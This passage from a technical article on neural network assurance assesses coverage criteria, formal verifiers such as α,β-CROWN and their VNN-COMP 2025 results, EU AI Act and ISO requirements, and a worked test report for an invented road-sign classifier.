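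NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to tell what share of the testing is done or when to stop. Its designers wanted it to reflect every layer, but Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they examined. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

Adding up the absolute covariances also discards information about which neurons vary together. The review gives two examples for a layer of three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute entries of each covariance matrix add up to 16, so NLC cannot distinguish the two cases. Kim and colleagues prefer the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs fill. It is 56 in the first case and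 48 in the second.

The determinant, however, is zero whenever one neuron's output never changes or the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons. Suites A and B above would both score zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant can also fall when testers add inputs, so it does not solve NLC's main problem.

NLC's defects follow from its lack of thresholds. NC and k-multisection coverage count discrete items that, once covered, stay covered regardless of the order in which tests are run. They can therefore be used as stopping rules, but the correlation studies found that they are not good predictors of failures.

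### The disputed ranking of test suites

Yuan and colleagues evaluated coverage criteria by whether they ranked three test suites in the expected order. One was an original test set of 10,000 images. They made the other two by repeatedly adding random noise to 100 of those images, producing 10,000 images for one suite and 100,000 for the other. They expected the original to score highest, then the larger noisy suite, then the smaller one.

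Kim and colleagues object that a noisy copy may look repetitive to a person but be new to the network. They compared histograms of neuron activations on CIFAR-10 and found that suites built from 100 random images stayed very close to the full test set, while suites built from 100 similar images differed from it about 200 times as much. The objection is fair for this measure of diversity, but an average histogram shows little about how many distinct scenes a suite contains. A tester checking whether the network can recognise different dogs would reasonably call 10,000 photographs more varied than 100 photographs with noise.

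A second expected ranking is less well supported. Yuan and colleagues assumed that inputs altered by an attack, but still classified as before, make a weaker test suite than the original inputs. Kim and colleagues tested this with 101 mutants, which are copies of a network into which a tool had introduced mistakes that developers typically make. The altered inputs exposed 46 of the mutants and the original inputs exposed 44. The difference is too small to show that the altered inputs are better, but they were clearly not much worse.

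Coverage does not have to agree with any other property of a suite, though both rankings are based on the assumption that it does. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a crash reveals a fault while covering a small part of the program, and a large suite of routine cases can cover most of the program without revealing any faults. Similarly, a low correlation in the experiment with adversarial inputs in suites of equal size refutes the claim that coverage measures the power to reveal errors, but coverage could still be a good measure of variety.

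### Transformer language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separate these two properties in *Antidote or Placebo?*, which tests coverage criteria on Transformer language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They treat the outputs of each attention and feed-forward module as neurons and average each neuron's output over all tokens in a text. Under NC, for example, a text covers a neuron if its average output exceeds a threshold.

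To test sensitivity to errors, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and altered them in two ways. Noisy texts contained small changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". Erroneous texts contained similar changes that altered the answer, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". Adding 5,000 texts of each kind to the original suite had these effects on the decoder-only models, the type behind most current chatbots:

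| Criterion | Gain from noisy texts | Gain from erroneous texts |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| NBC | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Strong activation | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |

Almost all the extra coverage came from adding new texts, whether or not they caused an error. Ren and colleagues put the advantage of error-causing texts at 0.32% across all criteria and types of model. Their running text gives 0.28%, and the published results average about 0.23 percentage points, but all three figures are negligible. Many of the differences were statistically significant, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were large enough to be useful. As critics of NLC would expect, its average fell for every type of model when the researchers added texts of either kind.

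The experiments on variety went much better. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with suites made of slightly altered copies of a small subset of them. They used the same expected order as Yuan and colleagues, and the results for two of the settings were:

| Suite | Llama-2, NBC | BERT, NC with threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 varied texts | 45.0% | 83.0% |
| A larger suite of altered copies | 36.2% | 74.6% |
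| 5,000 altered copies | 26.3% | 65.7% |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison because the larger suite had lower coverage, which suite size cannot explain. Size could explain why the larger set of copies scored higher than the smaller one. The three suites ranked in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification settings and 18 of 22 translation and summarisation settings. Three suites can be ranked in six ways, so random scores would have produced the expected order in only five or six of the 33 classification settings.

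Most of the failures involved NLC or low thresholds. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, all three suites reached 100.0% NC on BERT. Testers can detect this problem by first measuring the coverage of a small, repetitive suite. If that coverage is already close to 100%, the threshold is too low to distinguish between suites.

Coverage also reflected the balance of categories, such as positive and negative reviews. A suite of 2,500 texts from one category gave Llama-2 an NBC of 31.3%. Doubling the number of texts from that category raised it to 32.7%, while adding 2,500 texts from another category instead raised it to 45.0%. The expected order held in 30 of 33 settings. However, a tester can count the categories directly if the texts already have labels. Coverage would be more useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to label, but Ren and colleagues propose this use without testing it.

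### Guided search on text

The same study also tested whether coverage helps a search to find failures. The program altered texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. It kept an altered text for further changes if that text raised coverage. Each method started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones for classification:

| Guidance | Texts that changed the model's answer | Extra time |
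|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The gain from NC is 15 texts, well within the chance variation of about 50 in either direction. The gain from all three criteria together is 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more failures, which is far too large to be luck. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35, but the results support 4.56.) For translation and summarisation, guidance by all three criteria degraded the outputs more than random changes did, but added more than two hours.

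These are the most favourable results for coverage-guided search in the studies discussed here, but coverage may not fully explain them. The unguided method altered the original texts, while the guided one could also alter its own earlier outputs. Guided texts may therefore have accumulated more changes, which would make them more likely to receive a different answer. More changes also make a text more likely to have a different meaning, in which case the new answer may be right. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of altered texts for further changes but choose them at random.

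The models are also small or old. Llama-2 has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023, while BERT has 110 million and dates from 2018. Ren and colleagues found similar results across this range, but current models are much larger, and measuring coverage takes more computation as models grow.

### Using coverage to measure variety

The evidence supports a modest use of coverage, which is to check whether a test suite contains many near-copies. Suppose a team has two sets of 10,000 unlabelled road images, one from a few long drives and one from many short ones. If the first has clearly lower k-multisection or boundary coverage, it probably contains more near-copies, and the team has a reason to label the second set instead. For this comparison, both sets must be the same size and be measured with the same thresholds or bounds. The team can't infer from the difference in coverage how many more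 failures to expect.

A suite's variety may be better measured from its inputs than from the neurons they activate. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who count faults by clustering similar failures, found that the diversity of image features in a suite was a better guide than coverage to how many clusters the suite would reach. The features come from a separate image network, so a tester can calculate their diversity without access to the neurons of the network under test. Kim and colleagues also report that input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa proposed in 2023, correlates strongly with fault detection. This measure describes each input by a short list of learned features and counts how many combinations of feature values the suite contains.

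Invalid inputs such as random noise, unreadable pictures and nonsense text can raise coverage, so testers should remove them before comparing suites. Even a varied suite of valid inputs can miss a fault that occurs only in a narrow range, as suite A did.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking any new criterion directly against real or deliberately introduced faults. Testers can build a series of suites, each containing the previous one, and measure each suite's coverage and the number of mutants it exposes. They should also compare different suites of the same size, to make sure that size alone does not produce the correlation. If coverage predicted the number of exposed mutants in both comparisons, testers would have a much better reason to spend hours of solver time on raising it.

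## Combining the evidence into one assessment

An assessor who has to accept or reject a network will usually have several results that measure different things. Averaging them into one grade would let a good result hide a serious failure, so the assessor should judge each on its own.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | How often is the network right on data like its training data? | Rare failures, harmful errors hidden in the average, changes in the data |
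| Accuracy on shifted data | How accurate is it after one particular change? | Changes that nobody tried |
| Concolic tests | Can a search find a failing input near these seeds? | Failing inputs that the search missed |
| Coverage | How varied is the behaviour that the tests produce? | Whether the answers were right |
| Proof | Can any input in this region change the label? | All inputs outside the region |

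Only the two accuracy figures estimate how often the network fails. Assessors should set their limits before they see any results, because it is easy to justify lowering them afterwards.

### How a verifier proves a property

A verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. The usual property is that the label stays the same. For a picture x₀ with label c and a distance limit d, the verifier must show that

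score of c on x > score of k on x

for every other label k and every input x within L∞ distance d of x₀. It does this by looking for a counterexample, an input in the region on which another label scores at least as high. If it can rule out every counterexample, it has a proof.

DeepConcolic's linear program fixes each ReLU neuron as on or off in advance, so it covers only one activation pattern. A verifier can cover all of them at once by letting the solver choose. Suppose a neuron's value u lies between l and h throughout the region, with l below zero and h above it. The solver gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and these constraints on the neuron's output v:

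v ≥ 0, v ≥ u, v ≤ h · a, v ≤ u − l · (1 − a)

The constraints force v = u when a is 1 and v = 0 when a is 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver that delays these choices. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies as it goes and splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only when it has to.

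The three-neuron network from the earlier sections illustrates this. Its last hidden neuron computes u₃ = ReLU(u₁) − 5·ReLU(u₂) − 0.25, with u₁ = x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the label is A if u₃ is above 0.01. At the input (0.75, 0.25), u₃ is 0.25, so the label is A, and the solver searches all inputs within 0.022 of it for one with a different label. It might first try an output of 0.05 for neuron 2, which lowers u₃ to 0 and seems to change the label. But u₂ is 0 at this input, so the output should be 0 too, and correcting it brings u₃ back to 0.25. The solver can't raise u₂ to 0.05 instead, because x₁ + x₂ would have to be 1.05 and its largest value in the region is 1.044. If the solver then splits neuron 2 into its two cases, it finds no counterexample in either.

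### Bounds and branching

Many verifiers calculate bounds instead. In the same region, u₁ lies between 0.456 and 0.544, and u₂ between −0.044 and 0.044. The lowest value these bounds allow for u₃ is

0.456 − 5 × 0.044 − 0.25 = −0.014

This is below 0.01, so the calculation proves nothing. It is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest u₁ with the highest u₂, and no single input produces both. u₁ is lowest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, while u₂ is highest when x₁ and x₂ are both high.

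Branching solves the problem by treating the two cases of neuron 2 separately:

| Neuron 2 | Formula for u₃ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| off | x₁ − x₂ − 0.25 | 0.206 |
| on | 4.75 − 4x₁ − 6x₂ | 0.03 |

Both bounds are above 0.01, so the label is A throughout the region. The proof took two cases, although three neurons could have eight patterns. Neuron 1 is on everywhere in the region, so the verifier never has to split it.

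*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* distinguishes complete verifiers from incomplete ones, which may fail to reach an answer. A verifier that uses bounds without branching is incomplete, as the example shows. With branching, a verifier for ReLU networks will eventually reach an answer, but it can take a very long time.

### Why some proofs take so long

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each clause joins three conditions with "or", and the task is to find values of 0 or 1 for the variables that make every clause true. For the clause "p or q or not r", a neuron can compute

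ReLU(r − p − q)

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. All these terms are zero together only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for every ReLU network would therefore be a fast solver for every such puzzle, and nobody knows one.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and practical ones can be easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Three tools solved all of them, although 100 variables allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values.

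### What verifiers could solve in 2025

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which teams run their verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The best tools in 2025 mostly combined bounds with branching and ran on graphics cards. α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, came first. These are some of its results:

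| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
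| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

*Reluplex* used the ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, as its case study. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances, each within a 116-second limit, though newer hardware accounts for some of the speedup.

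Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. The 1,080 instances that used sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters inflate that rate. The lower rates for photographs and Transformers understate the tool's performance, because the organisers of those benchmarks had removed many instances that a simple bound calculation could prove.

Parameter counts also don't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 instance but couldn't decide 75 of the 200 instances for the tiny Transformers. Some of the VGG16 instances allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer neurons whose sign is uncertain. The Transformers had only two or three layers, so these results give no reason to expect proofs about current language models.

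The road-sign results show that high test accuracy guarantees little about nearby inputs. The most accurate of the three networks scored 96.45% on German signs. For each network, the organisers picked three photographs and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably in brightness steps, which gave 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 43 of them. The two undecided instances involve at most two of the nine photographs, so at least seven photographs have a counterexample at the smallest change. These networks store most weights as +1 or −1 to save memory, so ordinary networks may do better.

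### How far to trust a proof

A proof about one photograph covers only the region around it. Fog or a tilted camera can change pixels by much more than any limit in the table. Testers can sometimes include such changes in the verification, for example by adding a network that generates them, but the proof then depends on how realistic that network is.

Verifiers can also be wrong. One benchmark in Kaulen and colleagues contains 50 instances, each with a hidden counterexample that standard attacks struggle to find. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of them as verified, and CORA wrongly reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the benchmark.

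On the photographs with 100 categories, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29. These total 219, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. Rounding may be part of the cause, since the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. NNV had no penalties and came first on this benchmark when the organisers required an exact violation on their own machine, but it had 19 penalties and came last when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

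Assessors can guard against such errors by running two verifiers that work differently and replaying every counterexample on the hardware that will run the network. A second verifier can also settle cases that the first leaves unresolved. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* finds that the best verifiers tend to solve different instances and that none consistently outperforms the others.

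### When to run a tester instead

When the verifier runs out of time, a tester is worth running on the undecided cases. The tester may find a failing input, which would settle that case as firmly as a proof.

It is also enough when the assessor only needs a failing input, for instance to show that a network breaks a requirement or to collect examples for retraining. Assessors usually try gradient attacks first, unless the requirement concerns particular neurons or branches.

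The first failing input that a concolic test finds may not be the closest one, so its distance from the seed is not a safety margin. In the three-neuron network, the concolic test for the seed (0.6, 0.3) moved each input by 0.06 to change the label. But lowering x₁ by d and raising x₂ by d reduces u₃ to 0.05 − 2d, so the label changes once d exceeds 0.02. A verifier can prove that no smaller change alters the label.

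### What official documents require

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, credit or policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems should withstand errors and faults, and providers should protect them against attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

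Legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). For cars, though, the Act leaves most requirements to vehicle-approval law.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require neuron coverage or formal proof, so providers have to justify what "appropriate" means for their system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects. A held-out accuracy figure alone is not enough for an assessor, because Article 15 covers robustness separately from accuracy.

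International standards give more detail about methods. ISO's (2020) technical report on testing AI systems lists six coverage measures for neural networks, including neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage, and has a separate clause on how effective they are. The report offers guidance and imposes no requirements. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, complains that the report spends a couple of sentences on each measure without explaining the measure's validity, and advises auditors not to demand compliance.

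A newer specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, appeared in November 2025. ISO (2025) describes its approach as risk-based: testers first identify what could go wrong, then choose suitable tests. The specification also includes a clause on specialist coverage measures. For a road-sign classifier, a risk-based plan would probably begin with the signs that are most dangerous to misread, and testers would need a reason to include neuron coverage at all. Another ISO standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness, according to BSI's *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*. The summary of a draft companion specification from ISO (2025) describes such analysis as complementing testing, not replacing it.

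Aviation has gone furthest towards using proof. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, published a joint report on formal methods for "learning assurance", EASA's term for evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process. In its contribution to VNN-COMP, Collins gives its own account of what authorities expect, rather than quoting a rule. It writes that makers of safety-critical functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to obtain approval, and that checking a trained network's correctness and robustness is crucial for showing that it has no unintended functions.

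Collins supplied the networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, along with three kinds of property to check. The estimate must change little when sensor readings change slightly, must move in the expected direction when certain readings rise or fall, and must lie in a given range for given readings. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 instances, and 23 of the properties were false. Proof is practical here because the networks are small and engineers can say how the output should behave.

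### A test report for a road-sign classifier

An invented manufacturer wants to sell a camera system that reads road signs and warns the driver. It plans to sell the system in its home country and in a neighbouring one. The network scores 99% on held-out photographs, each showing a different sign. The assessor sets the limits first and then collects these results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

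| Evidence | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 9,900 of 10,000, or 99.0% (98.8–99.2%) | at least 98.5% | met |
| Stop signs misread in the same set | 12 of 400, or 3.0% (1.7–5.2%) | at most 1% | not met |
| Accuracy at night | 985 of 1,000, or 98.5% (97.5–99.1%) | at least 97% | met |
| Accuracy in the neighbouring country | 1,760 of 2,000, or 88.0% (86.5–89.4%) | at least 95% | not met |
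| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 41% for the neighbouring country, 58% for 2,000 held-out photographs | none | look for near-copies |
| Verifier: 100 correctly read stop signs, changes of up to 2/255 per pixel | 58 proved, 9 refuted, 33 undecided | at most 5 with a label change | not met |
| Concolic tests on the 33 undecided photographs | label changes in 2 | counts towards the same limit | not met |

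The stop sign results alone justify refusing the network. Even the lower end of the interval is above the limit, so bad luck is unlikely to explain them. The overall accuracy barely reflects the problem because stop signs are only 4% of the photographs. Correcting all 12 stop sign errors would raise overall accuracy only from 99.0% to 99.12%. The manufacturer could reasonably argue that the camera captures each sign in many frames and that the system may read most of them correctly, but supporting that argument would require testing the whole system on video.

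The network's drop in accuracy in the neighbouring country is a reason to refuse it there. Such a drop is plausible, since one of the real road-sign networks in VNN-COMP fell from 96.45% accuracy on German signs to 88.17% on Belgian ones. The manufacturer could remove this objection by selling only in its home country.

Low coverage helps the assessor interpret the accuracy figure, though it is not a reason for refusal. Both sets have 2,000 photographs and the assessor used the same bounds for both, so the lower coverage suggests less variety. Suppose the assessor finds that the set with lower coverage shows only 100 signs, with 20 frames of each. In the worst case, the set gives no more information than 100 independent photographs, and the interval widens to about 80–93%. The interval is still below the 95% limit, so the verdict does not change.

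The verifier and the concolic tester found 11 photographs whose label flips after a change too small to see. Another 31 remain undecided, so the true number is between 11 and 42. That whole range is above the limit of 5, so more solver time would not change the outcome. If the tools had found only 3, the range would have been 3 to 34, and the assessor would have had to continue the search or refuse for lack of evidence.

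If the manufacturer retrains the network and tries again in the home country, the assessor should repeat all the tests with new photographs, because the old ones may have influenced the repair. By the 3/n rule, showing that the network misreads at most 1% of stop signs takes about 300 new photographs of stop signs with no errors. If the network misreads one, it takes about 470.
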